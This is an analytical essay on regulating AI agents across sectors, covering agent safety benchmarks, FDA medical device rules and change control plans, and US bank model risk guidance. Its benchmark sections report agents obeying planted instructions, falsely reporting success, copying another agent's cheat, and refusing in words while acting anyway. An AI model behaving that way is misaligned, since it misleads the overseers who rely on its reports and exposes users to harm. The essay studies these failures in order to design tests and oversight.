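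*BLINDSPOT* (2026) found that the rate of unsafe task completion varied far more between models than between fields. Within individual fields, such as finance and software operations, GPT-5.6 Sol completed tasks unsafely in 1–2% of runs and Mistral Large 3 in 54–61%. Every model did worst on tasks that crossed from one field to another, where the rates for these two were 3% and 64%. The mix of scenarios and attacks also differed between fields, so the crossing may not be the cause. If it is, separate sector standards could miss failures that occur when, for example, a hospital agent moves information from clinical records into billing.

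The differences between fields have no settled explanation. Li and colleagues suggest that models may be more familiar with standardised shopping procedures. Task length doesn't explain the gap between retail and car insurance, because retail tasks require 4.4 actions on average and insurance tasks 4.7. The insurance policy document is more than twice as long as the retail one, which may have made its rules harder to follow. Such a gap can also close quickly. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 65.8% of its attempts at insurance tasks that Opus 4.6 had failed more than nine times out of ten. A sector limit based on current models' weaknesses could therefore be out of date within a year.

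### Why averages hide the worst case

An overall failure rate is a weighted average of the rates in each field:

overall rate = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

Here *p* is the failure rate in a field and *w* is that field's share of the test. Suppose an agent fails in 1% of runs in most fields but 40% in healthcare, and healthcare makes up 5% of the test. The overall rate is just under 3%, which looks respectable but is almost useless to a hospital. Weighting by actual use would not necessarily help, since Anthropic's sample of tool calls suggests the average would mostly reflect programming.

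The Claude model in *Mind the GAP* had an average safety rate of about 80% across the six fields, but roughly half of its runs in software operations were unsafe. A field with a high overall safety rate can also account for much of one kind of failure. Legal work had the second-highest average safety rate in the paper, but under prompts that stressed safety, it produced 108 of the 219 cases in which a model refused in words and acted anyway.

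Success rates also vary between tasks within a field, which an average doesn't show. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of all attempts in Li and colleagues' test. If every task had the same chance of success, the model would have completed almost none of them 20 times in a row. It did so for 47.5% of the tasks, so its failures were concentrated in the rest. A bank would want to know which tasks the model failed, and whether they included payments.

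### Which failures can a common test catch?

A test shared across sectors works best for failures that show up in the agent's own records, whatever the work is about. For example, a tester can check an agent's log to see whether it made the tool call it claimed. The tester can also plant an instruction in a document, give the agent access to more systems than the task needs, or put another agent's cheat in a shared record, as Vaid did. Some of these tests could even have the same pass mark in every sector, because an agent should not alter its own log or use a credential that nobody gave it, wherever it works.

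Other failures are invisible without knowledge of the field. The agent has permission, uses the tool correctly and honestly reports what it did, but the action is wrong. A dose may be normal for most patients and dangerous for one with kidney disease. A credit refusal may rest on a factor that the law forbids. An agent can also expose sensitive information during an ordinary request, without any attacker, as *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) points out. To recognise such a leak, a tester has to know who is entitled to see what, for example that a ward nurse may need a diagnosis that a receptionist does not.

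This group could be large. *GuardianAgentBench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 580 scenarios in areas including finance, customer service and email, and the best configuration scored only 74.8 out of 100. In the stronger models, 52–57% of failures were omissions of a required tool call, such as checking for conflicts before creating a calendar event. Agents in any sector can skip a step, but only someone who knows the workplace can list the required steps. A common standard could supply the test software and let each sector list the steps.

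Li and colleagues' results give more support to common tests. On average, 80% of the failures they classified involved an agent that did not recover from a tool error or failed lookup, and sometimes carried on as if the action had worked. A general test can create a tool error in any setting. In another 10%, the agent changed the records successfully but left them in the wrong state, which the tester could recognise only by knowing the organisation's policy. The two studies sort failures differently, so their percentages cannot show how much of the problem is common to all sectors.

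Many failures, such as obeying planted instructions, falsely reporting success and copying another agent's error, can be tested the same way in every sector. The sector matters only for setting the tolerable rate, which depends on how much work the agent does and how much harm each failure causes. Suppose an agent falsely reports success in 0.1% of tasks. At a hospital where it handles 2,000 referral letters a day, two patients a day could miss an appointment without anyone noticing. In a private inbox with 20 messages a day, it would make one false report every 50 days, probably about something the owner could fix.

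## What do medical device standards show, and could they govern an agent?

Medical devices are a good test of the sectoral approach, because their regulators already have detailed standards and can keep a product off the market. The rules suit an agent that a company sells for one clinical task. They work less well for an agent whose model, prompt and tools keep changing, and they may not apply at all to a general-purpose assistant that a doctor uses on a patient's records.

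### How software becomes a regulated device

In the United States, software is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment, regardless of the technology it uses. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy for device makers, quotes the FDA's position that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices". European law also starts from the intended purpose, but the AI Act adds a second set of duties for many of the same products.

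The device's risk class then determines how much scrutiny it gets. Most low-risk (Class I) devices go on sale without a review. A moderate-risk (Class II) device usually needs 510(k) clearance, for which the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the "predicate". A high-risk (Class III) device needs full approval based on evidence of its own safety and effectiveness. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk can use a route called De Novo.

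Medical device standards describe how to produce the evidence. The main ones for software are ISO 14971 on risk management, IEC 62304 on software development and ISO 13485 on the maker's quality system. None sets a maximum error rate. Instead, limits come mostly from case-by-case review, in which the maker proposes limits for its own device and the regulator's reviewers accept or reject them. This weakens a common argument for sectoral standards, that a sector's own committee can write limits that a general committee cannot.

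### ISO 14971 and the estimate of risk

Under ISO 14971, the maker lists the hazards (potential sources of harm), works out how each could lead to a hazardous situation, and estimates how likely and how severe the resulting harm would be. It then reduces the risk, preferably by changing the design, otherwise by adding protective measures, and only as a last resort by warning the user. The maker compares the remaining risk, called residual risk, with criteria it set beforehand. It also weighs the device's overall residual risk against the medical benefit and keeps collecting data after release.

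An invented example shows how this works for an agent that updates medication lists. It writes a wrong dose in 1 of every 1,000 updates, and nurses miss 1 in 10 of those errors. One wrong dose in 20 that reaches a patient causes serious injury. The probability of serious injury is therefore:

1/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/20 = 1/200,000 per update

At 1,000 updates a day, that is about 1.8 serious injuries a year. If a pharmacist has to approve every dose change and catches nine-tenths of the remaining errors, the residual risk falls to about one serious injury every five and a half years. The maker must also check whether this control creates new hazards, such as nurses checking less carefully because they rely on the pharmacist.

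The method can be applied to any agent, but the first number in the calculation is unreliable because the maker measured it on one model with one prompt. A new model could raise or lower it by a factor of four. The probability of a successful prompt injection is even harder to estimate. Attackers adapt, so their success rate in last year's tests may be a poor predictor of next year's, and any figure the maker gives will be close to a guess. The maker can still list prompt injection as a hazard and control it by limiting what the agent can change.

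### IEC 62304 and the model as a bought-in part

Under IEC 62304, the amount of development work depends on the worst harm that a software failure could contribute to:

| Safety class | Possible harm | Main work required |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | Development plan, requirements, system tests, controlled release and maintenance |
| B | Injury that is not serious | The same, plus a software architecture and tests of the parts and of how they fit together |
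| C | Death or serious injury | The same, plus a detailed design of each software unit and stricter criteria for accepting it |

When choosing the software's safety class, the manufacturer assumes that the software will fail. This assumption applies only to the classification, which the Johner Institute says manufacturers tend to overlook. Controls outside the software can lower its class, and a manufacturer can put parts of a product in different classes if it keeps them from interfering with one another. Unlike IEC 61508, the general functional-safety standard, IEC 62304 has no numerical failure targets.

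A language model from another company fits the standard's category of "software of unknown provenance", which covers generally available software that wasn't developed for the device. For classes B and C, the maker has to specify what such a component must do and review the supplier's list of known faults. That works for a database with numbered bugs, but a language model has failure rates rather than a list of bugs, and a maker cannot write a detailed design for each unit of a trained network it did not build. The practical solution is to have conventional software around the model make the dangerous decisions, which rules out much of what people want from an agent.

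The revision of IEC 62304 will not solve this soon. According to the Johner Institute, the working group received just under 1,500 comments on its 2025 draft and decided to issue a second committee draft. The institute expects a final draft in 2028 and publication perhaps in 2029. NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) reports that two levels will replace the three classes. Level I corresponds to class A, and level II to classes B and C. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, reports that the July 2026 working draft puts its AI guidance in an annex that adds no mandatory requirements.

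The new edition is also set to cover all "health software", including fitness apps, instead of only medical device software. The link to ISO 14971 has loosened as the scope has widened, and the draft text described by the Johner Institute lets a maker justify using a different risk process. The wider scope would still leave out a general office agent, because it covers only software meant specifically for health or care.

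### ISO 13485 and changes that nobody made

ISO 13485, the core of the FDA's binding quality rule since February 2026, covers how a device maker runs its design work, suppliers, complaints and corrections. The FDA still inspects companies itself and does not accept a certificate instead. For agents, the supplier requirements may be the most useful part, since they give the developer a reason to demand notice from its model vendor before the model changes.

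Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the new rule requires verification after release when the maker changes the design, but a generative AI device's performance can drift without any distinct change. She suggests that the rule may need updating. She also notes that the maker has to derive its pass marks from design requirements, and that the FDA's 2026 discussion paper does not explain how to write those requirements for a system whose output varies.

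### Approving changes in advance

Normally, a manufacturer must file a new submission with the FDA before significantly changing a device's design, components or intended use. For software that changes every few weeks, that would mean almost continuous review. The FDA's solution is the predetermined change control plan, which Congress wrote into law in December 2022. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance for AI devices.

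The plan has three parts, shown here with a hypothetical agent that collects a patient's blood sugar readings and adjusts insulin within a doctor's instructions:

1. *Description of modifications.* The maker lists each change it expects to make. One entry might be a move to a later version of the same vendor's language model.
2. *Modification protocol.* The maker fixes the test data, methods and pass marks. The new model might have to record readings correctly in 99.5% of 5,000 test conversations and recognise every one of 200 emergencies.
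3. *Impact assessment.* The maker sets out the benefits and risks of each change and explains how the tests control the risks. A newer model might understand more accents but be too ready to accept a dose that the patient has misremembered.

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. When the maker later wants to change the device, it checks first whether the plan lists the change, and then whether it can follow the protocol exactly. If both are true, it makes the change without a new submission, records it and updates the labelling. If the plan does not list the change, the normal rules apply. If the plan lists the change but the maker departs from the protocol, for example because the new model misses a pass mark, the maker will probably need a new submission. Releasing the change without one would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded", which allows the FDA to seize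 it or seek an injunction.

The guidance covers changes that software makes automatically as well as those that people make. The device has to stay within its intended use, however, and the maker has to be able to describe each change beforehand. Applied to the insulin agent, these conditions would probably give the following results:

| Change | Could a plan cover it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The maker retrains the model on new conversations | Yes | The maker can fix the method and pass marks first |
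| The maker adopts the vendor's next model | Probably | The old version can stay in use until the new one passes |
| The vendor alters the model without notice | No | The change reaches patients before anyone tests it |
| The maker rewords the prompt to ask clearer questions | Yes | The task and tests stay the same |
| The maker adds advice on blood pressure drugs to the prompt | No | The intended use changes |
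| The agent gets a new connection to the same glucose meter | Yes | The maker can test the same readings |
| The agent gains the power to order prescriptions | Very unlikely | It creates new hazards and probably a new intended use |
| The agent chooses new tools while running | No | Nobody can describe the tools in advance |

Combinations of changes are also hard to test. Three model versions, four prompts and five optional tools give 3 × 4 × 2⁵ = 384 possible configurations. A new prompt that is safe with the old model may be unsafe with the new one, so a protocol that tests each change separately could miss the problem. The maker can avoid this by testing the complete agent before every release and limiting the number of configurations in use.

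If a protocol lets each version perform one percentage point worse than the last, ten updates could lower performance by ten points without violating the plan. A sound protocol would compare every version with the one the FDA originally reviewed.

Device makers have no good way yet to handle a vendor's changes to its model. Arnold & Porter (2026), a law firm, reports that the FDA has asked how makers should detect and evaluate these changes. Innolitics advises makers to negotiate the right to stay on a fixed version and to receive notice of changes. In 2024 it proposed rerunning a performance test every night, which would catch many unannounced changes but could leave patients exposed to a changed model for up to a day.

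### What the FDA has authorised, and what it is considering

The FDA has cleared at least one device that comes close to being an agent: UpDoc, a prescription app for adults with type 2 diabetes who take insulin. Its developer announced it in June 2026 as the first cleared medical software with language models that talk to patients, although the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* record dates the clearance to 23 December 2025. The agency classified it as a drug dose calculator, and its predicate was an earlier insulin system, d-Nav. *K253281 UpDoc*, a third-party copy of the record, shows that the review took 85 days and that the clearance includes a change control plan.

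The law firm Steptoe explains that UpDoc's language model handles only the conversation, and a fixed algorithm calculates the dose within a treatment plan set by the patient's doctor. UpDoc therefore uses the containment approach that IEC 62304 encourages, and its clearance is weak evidence that the FDA would accept a language model that chose doses itself.

The FDA cleared UpDoc's product for managing insulin, but the company markets a broader platform. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, UpDoc says clinicians can use the platform to deploy agents that connect to health records and perform various care tasks. A hospital that bought it for other work could not assume that the FDA had reviewed that work.

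The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, proposes rating each function by how independently it acts, from giving information to taking action without supervision, and by how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The paper is not guidance and does not commit the FDA to anything. According to Innolitics, its examples rank autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection below autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

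Lenz compares the two scales to probability and severity in ISO 14971, since less supervision makes an error more likely to cause harm. The comparison is imperfect because probability depends on more than autonomy. A highly autonomous agent that rarely errs could be safer than one that errs often under a supervisor who has stopped checking.

The paper also proposes to assess devices somewhat as medicine assesses doctors, through competence tests followed by supervised practice. Innolitics lists ten areas for testing. Several are clinical, such as adjusting a dose for a patient's weight or kidney function. Others would suit a bank equally well, including resistance to prompt injection, consistency across repeated runs, recognising tool errors, and stopping for human approval before an irreversible action. The FDA's list is some evidence for a layered approach, because a common standard could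 supply the methods for testing the second group.

After these tests, a maker might compare outputs with past cases, run the device silently alongside normal care, use trained actors as patients, have clinicians judge real cases, or carry out a prospective study. The maker would have to evaluate the finished device as users receive it, not the underlying model alone. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a proposed voluntary file in which model developers could give the FDA confidential information for device makers to cite in their submissions. This could save makers some repeated work, but Innolitics reports that the agency recognises developers' "limited incentive to disclose".

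The FDA proposes no separate framework for agents. It says some agents may be devices and others not, and asks whether an agent's ability to plan over several steps and use outside tools calls for extra evaluation. Covington also notes that the paper does not explain how much evidence each level of risk would require, or how the levels relate to the three existing device classes. Answers could take years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on changes to AI devices in April 2019 and the final guidance in December 2024. At the same pace, guidance on generative AI would arrive in 2032.

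The FDA is also considering accepting more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics supports this, arguing that a premarket study captures only one version at one time and can bankrupt a small company. Lenz observes that the FDA has offered similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them. Monitoring would catch drift that no premarket study could, but only if someone compares the outputs with the right answers. The first patients would also bear more of the risk.

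*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, providers and companies sent the FDA hundreds of comments. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales but wants the FDA to exclude software that is not legally a device (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). Provider groups want developers to be responsible for safety and performance (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that could do a doctor's work.

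### How well has the system worked for AI devices?

The FDA has authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, according to Steptoe. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, 2025) covers 950 devices authorised up to November 2024. Sixty of them (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and they mainly affected devices with no reported clinical validation.

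The early recalls suggest that premarket review misses faults that show up quickly in ordinary use. They also show that the sector can catch faults after release, since someone noticed these and the makers had to act. No comparable system exists for an agent in a private inbox. The link between recalls and missing validation does not prove that clinical studies would have prevented the recalls, because devices with and without studies may differ in other ways. The devices also predate UpDoc and mostly perform narrow tasks such as analysing scans, so their 6.3% recall rate is not a forecast for agents.

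### Standards for autonomy, and a trial in Utah

The medical field's work on autonomy began with robots and electrical equipment. A 2017 IEC technical report, TR 60601-4-1, describes a device's autonomy by who monitors the situation, who generates the options, who selects one and who carries it out. This breakdown would suit agents well. An insulin agent might monitor readings and suggest a dose, while a doctor selects it and the patient injects it.

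ISO (2025) lists a proposal to replace the report with a technical specification, IEC TS 60601-4-1, on medical equipment with "a level of autonomy". A joint group under ISO's robotics committee is responsible for the proposal, which went to a vote on 22 December 2025. It is on a 36-month track, so publication is unlikely before late 2028. The specification would provide guidance and interpretation. It probably wouldn't cover a software-only agent, because it belongs to a series on electrical equipment.

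Utah's approach is different, and closer to how a hospital supervises a new doctor. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, published by Becker's Hospital Review in October 2026, describes a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medications.

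If a reviewer finds no serious errors in *n* independent cases during a stage, the true error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Finding none in 100 patients therefore rules out error rates above about 3%, and finding none in 500 rules out rates above about 0.6%. That may be enough evidence for acne creams, whose worst effects are usually mild and reversible, but it would be far too little for insulin, where an error rate of 0.5% could kill patients.

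The pilot sets limits that fit one use, which is what supporters of sectoral standards want. Its staged review could also work in other fields. A bank, for example, could approve an agent's first 100 payments. But reviews of one model are poor evidence about its replacement, so if the company installs a new model after the 500th patient, a sensible rule would restart at least part of the count.

### Where the medical model fits

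The medical device approach fits best when one company sells an agent for one clinical purpose, as with UpDoc. The maker can list the hazards, reviewers know what a correct result looks like, and a change control plan has a clear boundary. One company is also responsible for the whole product, even if it bought the model from someone else. The drawback is that the agent has to stay narrow.

Device rules fit the hospital's office agent much less well. US law excludes software for the administration of a health facility from the definition of a device, so an agent that sorts referral letters would probably escape device rules even though a lost letter could delay a cancer diagnosis. It would not be given a risk class, because only software that meets the definition is classified by risk. The FDA's paper does not settle the boundary. Covington quotes it as acknowledging that some or all of the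 generative AI functions now in use in health care may not be "the focus of FDA's device regulatory oversight".

A doctor could also use the same agent for clinical work, asking it to summarise blood results, then to suggest a dose, then to update the medication list. The software would not change, and its maker might never have advertised it for treatment. The FDA can look beyond the label for evidence of intent, such as advertising, but it regulates products rather than doctors' decisions, and one doctor's choice would not normally turn an office tool into a device. A maker that wants to avoid device rules therefore has a reason to keep its claims general, even if it expects to sell to hospitals.

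Extending device rules to every assistant that a doctor might use would be unworkable, since the maker would have to test for medical uses it never planned. A common standard could at least require the tests that need no clinical knowledge, whatever the maker's declared purpose. Those tests would miss a plausible but dangerous dose. To guard against that, the hospital could block the agent from changing medication lists, or buy a product whose maker has declared the clinical purpose and accepted the review that comes with it.

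## What did bank model risk guidance achieve, and why does its replacement leave agents out?

Medical device rules apply to products, whereas bank supervision applies to the bank itself. Examiners can ask about any software a bank runs, whatever its vendor says it is for, so a general office agent cannot avoid scrutiny at a bank the way it can at a hospital. Banks have also long checked statistical models. From 2011 to April 2026, US banks did this under guidance usually called SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve number. The guidance that replaced it leaves out AI agents.

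### How SR 11-7 worked

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, wrote SR 11-7 together. The OCC issued the same text as *Sound Practices for Model Risk Management* (2011). The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many smaller banks, adopted the guidance in 2017.

The guidance defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The inputs could be qualitative, such as an expert's judgement, but the output had to be a quantity. The Federal Reserve described model risk as the possible harm from decisions based on models that are "incorrect or misused", so a bank could also be harmed by applying a sound model to the wrong problem.

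An invented credit-scoring model shows what banks had to do. It estimates the probability *p* that an applicant will default within a year:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = −4 + 5*d* + 0.8*m*

Here *d* is the share of monthly income spent on debt payments, and *m* is the number of payments the applicant missed in the past two years. Someone who spends 30% of their income on debt payments and has missed none gets a 7.6% probability of default. One missed payment raises it to 15.4%. The bank lends only if the probability is below 10%.

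The bank first enters the model in an inventory, with its purpose, owner, data and known limits. This also helps the bank notice when several models depend on the same data and could all go wrong together. Validation then has three parts:

- *Conceptual soundness.* Validators examine the design and the evidence for it. They might ask why a payment missed last month counts the same as one missed two years ago, or whether the developers had data only on people the bank had accepted.
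- *Outcomes analysis.* The bank compares estimates with what happened. If the model predicted 500 defaults among 10,000 borrowers and 650 defaulted, the excess is almost seven standard deviations, assuming that borrowers default independently. Chance would not explain that. A recession might, because it affects many borrowers at once, so validators would also look at other lenders' losses.
- *Ongoing monitoring.* The bank checks whether the model still suits its customers. If the share of self-employed applicants rises from 10% to 30%, the formula may need adjusting before any extra defaults appear.

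All of this depends on "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with the expertise to find problems, the independence to report them, and the standing to get them fixed. Validators do not provide it if their bonuses depend on how many loans the bank makes or if managers can ignore them.

SR 11-7 set no maximum error rate. Like the medical device standards, it described how to produce evidence without setting the limits. It left those to the bank.

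### The same steps applied to an agent

Suppose the bank now uses its office agent to prepare loan files. The agent reads payslips and bank statements, enters the applicant's income into the scoring model, asks for missing documents and marks the file as ready.

The agent would probably not have counted as a model under SR 11-7, since it produces text and actions instead of quantitative estimates. But its mistakes can badly distort the estimates of a model that does count. An applicant who earns $4,000 a month and is paid every two weeks has payslips of about $1,846. If the agent enters that figure as monthly income, an applicant with debt payments of $1,200 appears to spend 65% of their income on debts instead of 30%. The estimated probability of default jumps from 7.6% to 32%, and the bank refuses the loan, even though nothing is wrong with the model's formula. The model's validators might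 find the error when they check input quality, but they would be testing the agent only indirectly.

A bank that tried to validate the agent itself would run into difficulties at every step:

| Step | Credit-scoring model | Loan-file agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | One formula with one owner | A model version, a prompt, tools and permissions, any of which can change |
| Conceptual soundness | Validators can question each variable | The bank did not train the underlying model and cannot read its reasoning off a formula |
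| Outcomes analysis | Compare predicted and actual defaults | Somebody has to decide what the right action was in each file |
| Ongoing monitoring | Track applicants and default rates | Also watch for vendor updates and for rare but costly actions |
| Effective challenge | Validators can have the formula changed | Validators can restrict the agent or switch it off, but cannot alter the vendor's model |

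Unlike the scoring formula, the agent may give different answers for the same applicant, so validators have to test it many times. By the 3/*n* rule, they would need about 3,000 files without an error to conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.1%. At ten minutes a file, that takes 500 hours. However, the agent's errors are quicker to find, because a reviewer can check a payslip the same day, while the bank has to wait a year to learn whether a borrower defaults.

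This takes much more work when the vendor changes the model. If the vendor replaces it every two months, the bank either spends 3,000 hours a year checking files or relies on results from a model it no longer uses. The bank could reduce the work by rerunning a stored set of files with known answers, but that set gradually stops resembling the files that real applicants send.

Meghji, who was the FDIC's first chief innovation officer, writes in *The Fed Just Told You the Price of the Light Touch* that SR 11-7 is hard to apply when outputs vary, when the bank did not train the model and when vendors update it continuously. Meghji still advises banks to extend their existing model risk programmes to AI and record where they fall short, rather than build new ones. One of the hardest problems is deciding who holds the evidence. Meghji asks whether a bank whose agent fails to flag a suspicious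 transaction should produce its software supplier's documentation, the model developer's or its own.

An agent's actions cause a different problem. SR 11-7 dealt with decisions based on a model's output, so a person or another system could reject a strange estimate before acting on it. If the agent emails a refusal as soon as the score comes back, monthly monitoring may find the payslip error but will not help an applicant who has already lost the house. The bank needs limits on what the agent may do, approval for some actions and a way to reverse mistakes, none of which model validation provides.

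### Did the old guidance work?

There is little direct evidence that SR 11-7 reduced losses or bad decisions. The best-known model failure of the period came soon after its publication, in 2012, when JPMorgan lost more than $6 billion on derivatives trades known as the London Whale. Osterrieder's *Model Risk Governance* uses the case to illustrate model risk, because traders modified a model of possible losses in a way that reduced the reported risk. The bank's review found that a spreadsheet had divided by a sum instead of an average. JPMorgan's model review group had approved the new model.

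SR 11-7 lasted fifteen years, so one failure in its first year is not a fair test of it. But JPMorgan had the validation team that the guidance called for and still lacked effective challenge, which is harder for an examiner to see than an inventory or a validation report.

Others copied SR 11-7, which counts in its favour. Bank Wiki's *SR 11-7* calls it the de facto global template for model risk and says regulators in Britain, Australia and New Zealand refer to it. Banks now commonly keep a model inventory. This suggests that people who manage models find the structure useful, although banks may also have adopted it because examiners expected it. The FDIC's late adoption might allow a better test. Researchers could compare model failures between 2011 and 2017 at banks that were under the guidance and banks that were not, if they could find enough banks of similar size.

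The complaint that examiners applied the guidance too rigidly has better support. The 2011 text called for banks to review each model at least once a year to decide whether its existing validation was sufficient. Some banks and examiners apparently took this to mean a full validation every year. In 2025 the OCC told community banks that this was not required, and FindKnowDo's *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks* reports that examiners may no longer criticise a bank solely for how often it validates its models, if the frequency suits its risks.

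Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (2026) that supervisors had applied the guidance beyond its original purpose and "in unintended ways". The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, told regulators that examiners' outdated expectations discouraged responsible use of AI, according to the payments news site PYMNTS.

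Banks have an interest in lighter supervision, and Bowman was defending a change the Federal Reserve had just made. The OCC's correction is more persuasive because it concerns one specific demand that went further than the text. Under any future agent standard, examiners may likewise turn a flexible recommendation into a fixed requirement, because a yearly deadline is easier to check than the quality of a review.

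### What replaced it

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC withdrew SR 11-7 and issued new guidance, known as SR 26-2 or OCC Bulletin 2026-13. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the other documents they withdrew, including a 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering models and the OCC's 1997 guidance on credit scoring.

The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* now counts only "complex" quantitative methods as models. It excludes simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet calculation, and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The credit-scoring formula would still qualify, but a rule that refuses everyone with three missed payments would not. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may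 also be relevant to a smaller bank with many complex models or unusual activities.

The agencies also say that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote preserves their power to act on violations of law and on unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner therefore could not criticise a bank merely for having no inventory of its models, but the agency could still intervene if a bad lending model endangered the bank.

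The new guidance keeps effective challenge and the three parts of validation. Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management* notes that the agencies have become more flexible about independence, and now put the rigour of a review ahead of where the reviewers sit in the organisation. They also accept that validators may sometimes learn more by comparing a model with other models, or by using tools that interpret its behaviour, than by examining its theory. Both changes would make it easier to validate an agent built on a bought-in language model.

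The agencies left agents out anyway. A footnote calls generative and agentic AI "novel and rapidly evolving" and excludes both from the guidance, without defining either term. The next sentence adds that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls for any tool the guidance does not cover. In the payslip example, the guidance covers the scoring model but not the agent that feeds it, although the applicant sees a single decision.

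Including agents in the guidance would have given examiners little extra power, since they are not allowed to criticise a bank for departing from it. Banks lack an agreed description of a good validation for an agent. A large bank can write its own, but a small one will probably accept whatever its software supplier provides.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced the change and promised a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management in general and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI. The agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December 2026, so their specific questions remain unknown.

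### Prudent delay or a gap?

Bowman explains the exclusion by saying that new and fast-changing technologies may need a different approach, and that other risk management practices can support banks in the meantime. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* also reads the exclusion as a delay, on the grounds that AI is changing too fast for any fixed framework. It adds that SR 11-7 was meant to prevent the use of bad models, while the new guidance also recognises the risk of not using models at all. For example, a bank that avoids agents may be slower to detect fraud.

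The pace of change is a good reason to keep performance limits out of guidance, because a new model can perform much better than the last. But SR 26-2 has no such limits, so the pace of change is a weaker reason to leave agents out of it. A bank can keep an inventory of its agents and give someone the authority to challenge them, however quickly the models improve.

Vendors are also developing agents without waiting for guidance. Meghji reports that in May 2026 FIS, which supplies core banking software, said it was working with Anthropic on an agent meant to cut money-laundering investigations from hours to minutes. FIS also plans agents for credit decisions. Ten days later, its competitor Fiserv announced that it would build agents with OpenAI. Many banks could get agents through suppliers they have used for decades, without choosing a model themselves.

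Critics therefore see a gap in the guidance from the regulators with the most experience of overseeing models. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* points out that bankers must sort out many concerns about AI, especially agents, for themselves. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to drop their recent limits on supervisory criticism. Guidance on agents would not change much if examiners cannot easily criticise a bank before something goes wrong.

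Supervisors still ask banks about AI. By the summer of 2026, examiners from the OCC and the Federal Reserve were raising AI governance, vendor risk and kill switches in routine examinations (Tolomia (2026), in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). The same month, four federal agencies asked for comments on proposed guidance about outside suppliers (Federal Reserve (2026), in *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*). For banks that buy their agents, the supplier guidance may matter more than any model risk guidance.

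The most substantial response came on 4 November, when the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for "Super Intelligence". This is the OCC's new term for AI, taken from an executive order. The framework has sixteen components, from permitted use to internal audit, and the OCC says it applies mainly to generative and agentic systems.

The framework avoids the problem with SR 11-7's definition because the risk rating can depend on the consequences of a failure, how much authority the bank has handed over and how closely people supervise the system, rather than on how sophisticated the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. SR 26-2 would not count that simple agent as a model.

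Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises what examiners may look for. Before deployment and after any material change, a bank may document what an agent is for, which data and systems it can reach, which actions it may take and when a person has to review them. The loan-file agent, for example, could be allowed to request documents but not to send refusals. Some model risk principles still apply, with testing adapted to variable outputs and to models that a vendor keeps updating. Monitoring may cover rare events that cause serious harm as well as average performance, which is sensible because an average can hide such events.

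The bank may also plan for other people's agents that use its channels, such as a customer's AI assistant that logs in and moves money. The bank can control how such an agent identifies itself and how much it may transfer, but has no practical way to validate software it didn't buy or install. A login rule common to all sectors would help more here than another banking document.

The OCC's framework only partly fills the gap. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) points out that the framework is a resource for examiners, sets no expectations for banks, and doesn't require banks to use it to assess themselves. Nearly every control in it is something a bank "may" or "could" do. It also applies only to the OCC's own examiners.

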